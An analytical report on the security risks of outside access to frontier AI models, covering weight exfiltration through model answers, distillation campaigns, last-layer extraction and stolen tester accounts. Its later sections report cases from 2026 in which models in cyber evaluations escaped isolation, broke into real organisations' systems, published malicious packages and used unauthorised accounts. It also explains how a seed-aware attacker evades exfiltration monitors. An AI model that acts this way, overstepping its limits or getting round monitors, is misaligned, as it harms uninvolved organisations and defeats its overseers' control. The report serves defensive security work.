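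Rinberg and Carrell's team had a small model draft an answer and then ask a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits had to leave the protected machines. This closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Much of the gain came from making the small model check its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, the small model corrected its answers to 7.9 per cent of the questions that only the stronger model had got right, compared with 6.5 per cent when it answered its own yes-or-no questions. An auditor would therefore learn little this way about what the stronger model can do.

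Developers can also check whether a server's answers have been tampered with. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers by influencing the choice of tokens (words or parts of words). A model picks its tokens partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If a second, trusted server replays the request with the same seed, it should produce almost the same tokens, and unexplained differences suggest tampering. For a 1,000 GB model on a service that sends 1,000 GB a day, they estimate that the check would increase the time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200.

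The delay helps because it gives the developer time to notice the theft and because the model is older by the time the thief has it. Brown and colleagues calculate the thief's chance of finishing undetected as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of discovery on any one day and T is the number of days the theft takes. With a 1 per cent daily chance of discovery, a one-day theft succeeds 99 per cent of the time and a 200-day theft 13 per cent. If the thief first compresses the weights from 8 bits per parameter to 1.15, the 200-day theft takes only 29 days and its chance of success rises to 75 per cent. The developer therefore has to consider compression and verification together.

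Small rounding differences between machines also weaken verification, because they occasionally change a token in an honest answer. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers, depending on the model. They built a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent. It took a median of 6 to 14 answers to catch attackers who didn't know the seed. Attackers who knew the seed could imitate the honest mismatches, and on one of the four models they went undetected for all 250 answers in the test while hiding about 0.03 bits per token.

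At that rate, the trillion-token service would leak the full weights in about 263 days and the compressed ones in 38, if the attacker received every answer. An attacker who received only 1 per cent of the answers would need 72 years for the full weights or 10 for the compressed ones. Either way, the weights of a model that will be out of date within months are fairly safe from this method, but small secrets are not. A typical 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,400 tokens, a few long answers, and if that key protects another copy of the weights, leaking it could expose the weights too.

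Anthropic said in 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Physical limits on bandwidth would be harder for an attacker to switch off than software limits. Neither kind prevents an attacker inside the data centre from using the model there, unmonitored, and sending out only the results, which Redwood Research lists as a remaining concern.

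The developer already runs servers for its own staff and customers, so most of the risk of a hijacked server exists whether or not an outside auditor has access. The auditor's account gives no control over the server, and the auditor's access adds to the risk only if it helps someone break in, for example through a flaw in the software that handles requests.

### When remote use isn't enough

Agencies keep their most sensitive work on networks cut off from the public internet, so users there can't send requests to a developer's ordinary data centre. Connecting the two would keep the weights with the developer but put the agency's secrets at risk. To use the model for this work, the agency needs a copy of the weights on its own network.

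Even where a connection exists, the request itself may be secret. An analyst who asks a model to summarise an intercepted message reveals that somebody intercepted it. The developer's filters and logs, which help protect the weights during remote access, would then expose classified material to people who aren't cleared to see it. Possible solutions are to clear some of the developer's staff or to run the model on machines whose operators can't read the data.

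The remaining reason is fear of being cut off. In February 2026, the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Gives Pentagon AI Model Access After Anthropic Dustup* (2026). A military that has built its planning around a model may not want to depend on a company that can withdraw it during a dispute or a crisis.

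This is the weakest of the three reasons for handing over the weights, because a copy reassures the agency by taking away the developer's ability to switch the model off. The copy also falls behind as the developer releases newer models. Buying from several suppliers, or agreeing a long notice period before access ends, would address much of the agency's concern without creating another copy that could be stolen.

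### Who holds the weights on classified networks

Agencies mostly use an arrangement between weight transfer and remote inference, in which a cloud company runs the model inside the classified network. In January 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced that customers of its Top Secret cloud could use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models. That June, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* introduced custom models that agencies were already using. Nobody outside classified environments could have these models, so they count as unreleased. In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude for government* listed them as available for classified work through Bedrock, and Anthropic also offered Claude in AWS's Secret region.

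A model can't run without its weights, so copies must be on machines in those regions. AWS runs the machines, so the developer has in effect transferred the weights to AWS, while the agency uses them remotely. The agency's staff can misuse the model, but they don't hold a copy of the weights that could be stolen or leaked. The arrangement adds at most one organisation that could lose a copy, AWS, which specialises in running data centres.

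Outsiders can't easily check the details that determine how well the host is shut out. AWS says that in its GovCloud regions, which handle sensitive but unclassified government data, neither its own operators nor the model provider's can access requests, answers or weights during inference. This claim doesn't cover access when staff store or update the weights, and it doesn't establish that the Secret and Top Secret regions work the same way.

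OpenAI reached its own deal for classified use in February 2026 with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs and updates the safety filters, cleared OpenAI staff stay involved, and no models go onto devices in the field. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks its terms. The document does not specify whose machines hold the weights. Still, the deal keeps most of the controls of remote use in place on a classified network, including OpenAI's ability to cut off access, which an agency afraid of losing the model would most like to remove.

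Cloud companies probably also hold copies of the weights to serve their commercial customers. Habryka inferred that Claude's weights were in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, because Anthropic sold Claude through many Amazon and Google cloud regions and had just added Microsoft. If so, a senior executive at one of these companies could order staff to extract the weights from a machine the company physically controls. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three would think such an attempt worthwhile within the next year.

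Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that the company applied the same protections in every environment, including the cloud, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Another employee doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, and said that Anthropic's commitments did not cover such an attack in any case. The two sides never settled whether a cloud company's executives count as Anthropic's "insiders". Neither employee disputed that the hosts had copies. Habryka's 6 per cent is a personal guess at the chance that any of the companies would consider an attempt worth the risk, and the chance of a successful theft would be lower.

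If the hosts do have copies, the risk from one more site should be compared with the combined risk from all the sites that already hold the model. Suppose each commercial site has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing the weights each year, and a new classified site has a 0.1 per cent chance. For a model on sale at 30 sites, adding the classified site raises the yearly chance of a loss from 13.96 to 14.05 per cent, which hardly matters. For an unreleased model that the developer keeps at a single site, it raises the chance by a fifth, from 0.5 to about 0.6 per cent.

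## Copying a model through its answers

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights at one well-guarded site, others can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student.

The copier first picks a skill, such as programming, and writes or gathers prompts that exercise it. It sends these to the teacher and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. Then it throws out the poor answers and trains the student on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train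 one of Alibaba's models.

The training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable. If q is the probability the student gave to a token that the teacher chose, the penalty for that token is −log q, and the penalty for a whole answer is the sum:

penalty = −Σ log q(token, given the prompt and the tokens before it)

The penalty is zero only if the student was certain of every token in advance.

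A capable copier probably wouldn't stop at distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training favours the attempts that succeed. On maths problems, reinforcement learning alone almost always beat distillation alone, and small models trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning did best. Distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve at least once in many tries, and reinforcement learning then taught it to solve them more reliably.

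The student learns to handle the kinds of prompts that the copier sent. The copier doesn't get the teacher's weights or architecture, and still has to supply its own starting model and computing power. Someone who stole the weights would also get the abilities that the copier's prompts didn't cover.

As with stolen weights, the developer's safeguards don't constrain the copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the answers it was trained on contain little about either, because it has picked up general reasoning. If so, filtering out dangerous answers isn't enough on its own to make distillation safe.

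### Recovering real weights through an interface

Distillation produces an imitation, but researchers have also recovered a small part of a model's real weights by sending it queries. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on the last layer, which turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

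If a model has 2,048 of these internal numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each prompt produces a list of 50,000 scores, but every list is a mixture of the same 2,048 patterns. Once an attacker has collected 2,048 different lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can learn the model's width, meaning how many internal numbers it has, by counting the lists collected before this happens. The patterns also reveal the layer itself, except for a mathematical transformation that the attacker can't determine.

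No commercial interface the team knew of returned the full list of scores. However, some showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users raise the scores of tokens they chose, a feature with several legitimate uses. The team could work out the full list by raising the scores of different tokens in turn.

The attack recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team recovered only the width, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. The team estimated that extracting the full last layers of these two versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it, to protect the weights.

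The last layer is a small share of a model, and the share shrinks as models grow. In the smallest of Meta's first LLaMA models, whose dimensions are public, it holds about 131 million of the 7 billion weights, or 1.9 per cent. In the largest, it holds 262 million of 65 billion, or 0.4 per cent. A thief couldn't run a model with this layer alone, but it reveals something about the design, which counts as a minor leak of know-how.

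OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini's team warned them. A provider can remove the feature that raises scores, or forbid users to combine it with probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The team saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond one layer, because earlier layers don't combine their inputs so simply. In 2026, researchers outside Carlini's team extracted the hidden reasoning of commercial models word for word, as Javaheri and colleagues recount. This reasoning gives someone copying a model better training material, but it doesn't reveal the weights.

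### The September 2026 accusations

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. According to the agencies, the companies reached Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers and grey-market "transfer stations", which forward requests and hide who sent them.

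Anthropic's report from the same month gives more precise figures, but only for Claude. Its list of companies partly overlaps with the agencies' list.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
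| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not stated |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

The total is about 190 million. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had attributed 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

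China rejected the advisory the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that US companies use too, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. At private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters, but they made no concrete commitments.

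Distillation is not in itself illegal, and American developers routinely distil their own models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models, so the accusation is mostly about fraudulent accounts, breaches of those terms and the scale of the copying.

People disagree more about how much distillation has helped. The US agencies call it the core of these companies' strategy, and a US official described it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called theft by distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

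The public evidence supports describing copying as "one factor" more than as "the core". Counts of exchanges show how hard a company tried to copy a model, and Alibaba probably would not have made so much effort without some benefit. But measuring that benefit would mean training the same model with and without the copied answers, which no outsider can do for Alibaba's or Moonshot's models. The results from Javaheri's team suggest that copied answers help most when a company also has the skill and computing power to do its own reinforcement learning. One of the advisory's details is also questionable, because it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, and OpenAI released GPT-5 months after the original R1.

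Whether the gains last is also disputed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that they may not, because developers are getting better at detecting and blocking large campaigns (quoted in Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Shanghai researchers raised a related concern in 2024, that developers who relied heavily on distillation would be left waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. Neither argument does much to reassure a developer whose newest model is being copied now, since a student model keeps what it has already learned.

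### What a few early testers could copy

All the campaigns Anthropic described in September targeted models that anyone could buy. It had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations. This is encouraging but weak evidence that restricted access prevents copying, because Anthropic can report only the attempts it notices, and the copiers could target strong public models instead.

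If 20 vetted testers each sent 2,000 requests a day for 30 days, they would collect 1.2 million answers. That is less than 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, but eight times the 150,000 it attributed to DeepSeek in February. A single tester would collect 60,000 answers, 12 times as many as the Shanghai researchers selected.

How much of a model a tester could copy depends on which abilities they want. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that copying a model's general ability requires a much larger set of prompts, because they must cover many fields, while someone who wants one valuable skill can use every query on it. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. A handful of testers is therefore unlikely to copy a whole model, but one dishonest tester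 might copy much of its skill in one area, such as finding software flaws.

A limit on output tokens that protects a model's weights does little to prevent someone from copying the model through its answers. One billion tokens is too few to carry the weights of a trillion-parameter model but enough for a million answers of 1,000 tokens each.

Early access also gives a copier a head start. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A copier with a source among the testers could begin three months before release and perhaps have its copy ready around the release date. The leak brings the copying forward by those three months if the developer will soon release the model anyway. But if the developer never intends to release it, the testers may be the copier's only source of answers, and the whole loss would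 then result from giving them access.

Testers may also see more than the public does, such as the model's raw reasoning or its token probabilities, and both help a copier. The final answer to a maths problem might be a single number, whereas the raw reasoning shows a student model how to get there. An interface that displays token probabilities gives the copier each figure directly. Without it, the copier sees only the token the model picked, and would have to repeat the prompt some 1,600 times to estimate a 20 per cent probability to within about one percentage point.

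Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that judging a defence requires specifying how many queries the copier can send, how much data it has, and what its interface lets it do. A vetted tester can send far fewer queries than a network of fake accounts but may have a much more revealing interface. The developer can adjust the interface for each recipient. A customer fixing software flaws doesn't need the model's raw reasoning, while an auditor checking whether a model hides its intentions may find little without it.

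Someone could also copy a model by stealing the testers' saved transcripts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and used them for distillation. An auditor's archive of thousands of hard questions and a new model's answers would be an excellent training set, and a thief could use it without ever querying the model. Deleting the archive early would reduce the danger, but auditors need records to defend their findings. Keeping the records on the developer's machines would avoid the extra copy but make the auditor somewhat less independent.

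### Defences and what they cost an honest auditor

Quotas are the simplest defence. They work badly when anyone can sign up, because a copier who reaches the limit on one account can open another. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. A tester on a short list of named organisations can't easily open extra accounts, so a quota should work much better in an early-access programme.

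But a quota tight enough to prevent copying would also prevent some audits. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 answers, an auditor needs about 30,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With 5,000 requests, the chance is 39 per cent. Since 5,000 answers were enough for the Shanghai project, no single quota would allow every useful audit and still prevent all useful copying.

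Withholding token probabilities makes it harder to recover a model's last layer, but Carlini's team showed that a slower version of the attack still worked if users could raise tokens' scores. Without the probabilities, auditors cannot see near misses, such as a harmful answer that the model came close to giving.

Developers also hide raw reasoning and show users a summary instead. Javaheri's team used a weak model to write approximate reasoning from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, then trained student models on it. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the reconstructions of Claude's and GPT's reasoning did about as well as students trained on the original reasoning. The team had no original reasoning from Gemini for comparison.

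The experiments covered only maths and students of up to 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models or other skills. Still, it suggests that summaries could hinder auditors more than copiers. A plausible reconstruction of what the model wrote is enough to teach a student to solve problems, but an auditor checking whether the model noticed it was being tested needs the original text.

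A third approach is to alter the answers so that they make poor training material. The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. Javaheri's team tested one such method at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. The method held students back at first, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings had almost caught up with students trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest setting, which left the teacher nearly useless, had a lasting effect.

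*DistillGuard* (2026) tests defences against a simple copier, on the reasoning that any defence that fails there will also fail against a more skilled one. But results from Javaheri's team show that a defence can pass the simple test and still fail once the copier trains further. Altered answers are worse for an auditor than a refusal, because if the developer's systems misclassify the audit as a copying campaign, the auditor will unknowingly measure a deliberately weakened model. Any agreement on early access should rule this out.

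Developers can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests. Anthropic describes the signs as huge volume in a few areas, repetitive prompts, and a focus on whatever is most valuable for training. Benchmark testing largely fits this description too. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, its accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day each, which an auditor running an automated test could exceed in an hour.

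Evidence that detection works is mixed. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but counted over 13 million exchanges in all. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Javaheri's team concluded from such reports that detection across many requests probably works only in hindsight. Detection should work better with vetted testers, who have no second pool of accounts and can tell the developer roughly what they plan to run. But a developer that knows the tests in advance could prepare the model for them. Honest researchers also face more paperwork, since Anthropic has tightened its checks on security research accounts after finding that copiers often exploited such accounts.

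The clearest success came from blocking a whole subject. Z.ai tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards restrict cyber requests, and eventually gave up. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The same block would stop an auditor from measuring how dangerous the model's cyber skills are, so the developer would have to lift it for auditors, who could then copy those skills.

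Contracts have done little to stop copiers who sign up under false names. They should work better with vetted testers, who sign under their own names and could lose their reputations and future access. A contract can forbid testers to train on the model's answers or share transcripts, and can require them to delete the transcripts by a set date. These terms interfere little with an honest auditor's work unless the ban on training is too broad. For example, an auditor might want to train a small model on the answers to detect signs of deception, and the contract should allow that.

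## Stolen accounts and weak partner systems

Quotas, contracts and logs all apply to an account, but the developer can't see who is using it. Someone who gets hold of a tester's login doesn't get the model's weights, but can use the model up to the tester's quota and with whatever relaxed safeguards the tester had.

A person usually logs in with a password, sometimes with a code sent to their phone as well. A program uses an API key, a long string of characters that it sends with every request. An ordinary API key works from any computer for anyone who has it, including someone who finds a copy in a public file.

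If five testers share one key, the developer's log shows a single busy user, which makes it hard to spot a sixth person using the key without permission. If the key leaks, the developer can't tell who lost it, and cancelling it interrupts everyone's work. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, researchers often get a single access point with a usage cap that they have to share with other testers.

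Accounts also stay open after the work is done. Suppose a developer runs four three-month projects a year, one after another, with ten outside accounts for each. Closing the accounts as each project ends would keep the number open at ten. Otherwise, 80 would be open by the end of the second year, and 70 of those would belong to people who no longer use them and wouldn't notice someone else logging in.

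A developer may vet an auditor carefully without ever hearing of the company that supplies the auditor's temporary staff or hosts its files. If ten partners each rely on ten suppliers, and each supplier relies on ten more, there are 1,000 companies two steps removed from the partners the developer chose. Most of them can't reach a model, but some may hold a password or document that would help an attacker reach one.

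### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme to let selected organisations repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* lists 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, and says around 40 more organisations received access.

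Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documents. The group, which met on the chat service Discord to gather information about unreleased models, also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

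One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to the company's systems. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used this person's credentials, while The Next Web says only that this person appeared to have helped, at least in part.

The group also had to find the model, and it guessed the address from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones. It had learned those naming habits from a previous data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, hackers took about 4 TB of data from Mercor after LiteLLM, an open-source tool it used, was compromised. LiteLLM's weakness allegedly stemmed from fake security credentials from a supplier called Delve. Few developers would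 check that many layers of suppliers when vetting a contractor.

The group learned where to look from the Mercor data, but the data didn't give it access. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security said in an email that the users got in "reportedly by just changing a model name" (quoted in Underhill, 2026, *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*). If that is right, the system checked that the contractor's login was valid but not which models it covered. That would be a more serious mistake than using a predictable address, because even random addresses leak through documents and conversation.

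The group reportedly gave Mythos only simple tasks, such as building websites, and no cyber work. Tom's Hardware says it did this to avoid Anthropic's attention. The members described themselves as curious, but the same access would have let someone else write working attacks on widely used software.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. Nobody reported that model weights were stolen.

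The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. In late April, according to the trade publication VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had shut the group out, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive capabilities. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any findings from its investigation since.

David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. His general point is sound, but it explains this incident poorly. According to AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026), the group came in through a computer system for outside vendors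 that help Anthropic develop its models. Anthropic would probably have used these vendors even if it had turned away every Glasswing partner.

The timing also counts against headcount as the explanation. At the invented rate used earlier, 0.0005 leaks per person per year, a group of 2,000 people has about a 0.3 per cent chance of a leak on any given day. First-day access is much easier to explain if the people responsible were already looking for new models and had a working login.

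Lindner also inferred that if a Discord group could get in, China must have too. A spy service could presumably have done the same, but that is not evidence that one did. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), concern about unauthorised Chinese access was still among the reasons for the US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 in June.

### Cyber tests that reached real systems

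In the Mythos incident, outsiders gained access to a vendor's system. In the summer of 2026, developers discovered that models had also escaped from partners' test systems and broken into the computers of organisations uninvolved in the tests.

The tests were mostly "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers and their partners usually switch off the filters that block cyberattacks to see what the model can do without them. Safety then depends entirely on keeping the model inside the simulation.

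Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it had broken into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The six runs made up three incidents, all involving the test environment of Irregular, a security company that works with Anthropic on evaluations.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the third, an internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the company was real. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact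 by the time of its report had not noticed the attacks.

Irregular, the partner, was at fault for its environment's live internet connection, which neither company knew about, and for choosing the unlucky name. Anthropic wrongly told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Both companies could have checked the connection before the tests, watched the runs as they happened, and read the records more carefully afterwards.

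Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is the right approach, because a developer can refuse to supply a model without filters until someone has shown that the test environment is sealed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, which the first search missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried it out in January during the same partner's tests. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases of similar severity.

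OpenAI had also used Irregular's environment, with a similar result. In a post about outside cyber tests, OpenAI (2026) says that one of its models exploited a real website whose address matched a fictional target's, then found and used credentials to operate the site. One partner's misconfiguration had therefore affected two developers' tests. Using a few well-run partners limits how many organisations can fail, but a mistake at one can affect every developer it works for.

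Tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, went wrong for a different reason. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it didn't say what they were allowed to do on the open internet. It later identified 19 events that went beyond the test's limits.

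Two of the events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services without permission. The others involved another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. The institute's monitoring detected the activity three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

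The unclear instructions were the institute's failure. OpenAI didn't say in its post how closely it had examined the plan beforehand. But a developer that lets a partner run its model without cyber filters should know whether the model will be online and what it may do there.

The most extensive of the 2026 break-ins involved no outside tester. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July models in the company's own cyber evaluations got past the controls isolating them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

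The models had found previously unknown software flaws, so this failure was harder to foresee than an open connection. But OpenAI had missed warnings. One of its teams noticed disallowed internet access in late May, and the leaders handling a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI also hadn't applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

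These were OpenAI's own failures, and refusing access to all outside testers would not have prevented any of them. Keeping a model in-house protects other organisations only if the developer contains it better than its partners would.

OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation of its research systems. It also requires monitoring of written reasoning in all evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

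For outside testing, OpenAI promised only a review in its August post. The review would cover how the company identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope, and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover what OpenAI expects of partners on isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. Those topics cover most of what went wrong, but the post sets no requirements for partners.

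### The October intrusion at Anthropic

A developer's suppliers expose it to attack even when it gives no outsider access to its models. In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). The agents entered through third-party software, eSecurity Planet reported that month in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...*.

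The researchers reached some sales, human resources and IT data, including meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. They did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

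Business data can still help someone who wants to steal a model. Pay records and private messages may show a spy which engineer to bribe, or help a thief write a convincing message asking for a password. They may also contain know-how. A developer faces this risk even if it refuses all outside access.

### Controls on accounts and partners

A *hardware key* is a small device containing a secret number that never leaves it. When a user logs in, the developer's server sends a random challenge. The device signs the challenge together with the address of the website, and the server checks the signature. If the user has been tricked into using a fake login page, the signature contains the fake page's address and the real server rejects it. An attacker can't reuse a recorded signature, because the next login will have a different challenge.

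A hardware key protects a tester against a thief but doesn't stop a dishonest tester from logging in for a friend. It also can't easily protect a program that runs tests overnight, because nobody is there to touch the device. For programs, the developer can tie access to approved computers. A chip in each computer holds a secret, and every request must include proof generated with it, so a leaked API key doesn't work anywhere else. A dishonest tester could still relay strangers' prompts through an approved computer, but the developer could trace all the traffic to that machine.

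Expiry dates limit how long an account or credential can be misused. The developer can set an account to close on the last day of a project, so that it stays open only if someone decides to extend it. The developer can also issue credentials that last an hour and renew automatically on an approved computer. A thief who copies one can use it for an hour at most, while an auditor's overnight test runs without interruption. Underhill recommends a stricter version, in which contractors get permissions only while a task needs them.

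Security checks on partners often consist of questionnaires and certificates. A certificate is only as reliable as the company that issued it, as the allegation about Delve shows. The developer can learn more from practical tests, such as logging in as a vendor and trying to open a model that the vendor shouldn't have, or trying to load a website from a test machine that is supposed to be offline. Each test takes minutes, but someone has to repeat it whenever the partner changes its systems.

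A duty to report breaches helps people who don't yet know they are affected. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later. The UK institute detected its problem on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. A contract could require a first warning within 24 hours, with details to follow.

However, testers have a reason not to report security lapses. Companies give them access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' good side. A tester who admits a lapse may fear losing access to the next model. The contract should therefore penalize concealment much more severely than a lapse the tester reports promptly.

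Developers should have to report as well, with enough evidence for others to check their claims. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in Irregular's environment. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, objected in a letter that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. Anthropic's plan to give METR all the transcripts would partly meet that objection.

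The table shows whether each control would have stopped each incident.

| Incident | Hardware keys or device-tied access | Expiry dates | Checks on the partner | Duty to report breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Probably, unless the contractor's employee passed on the group's requests | No, because the employee still worked there | Yes, if the check included trying a vendor's login on restricted models | No, but a vendor that noticed could have ended the access sooner |
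| Tests in Irregular's environment | No, because nobody misused a tester's account | No | Yes, by trying to load a website from the test machines | Perhaps the later cases, if anyone had noticed the one in January |
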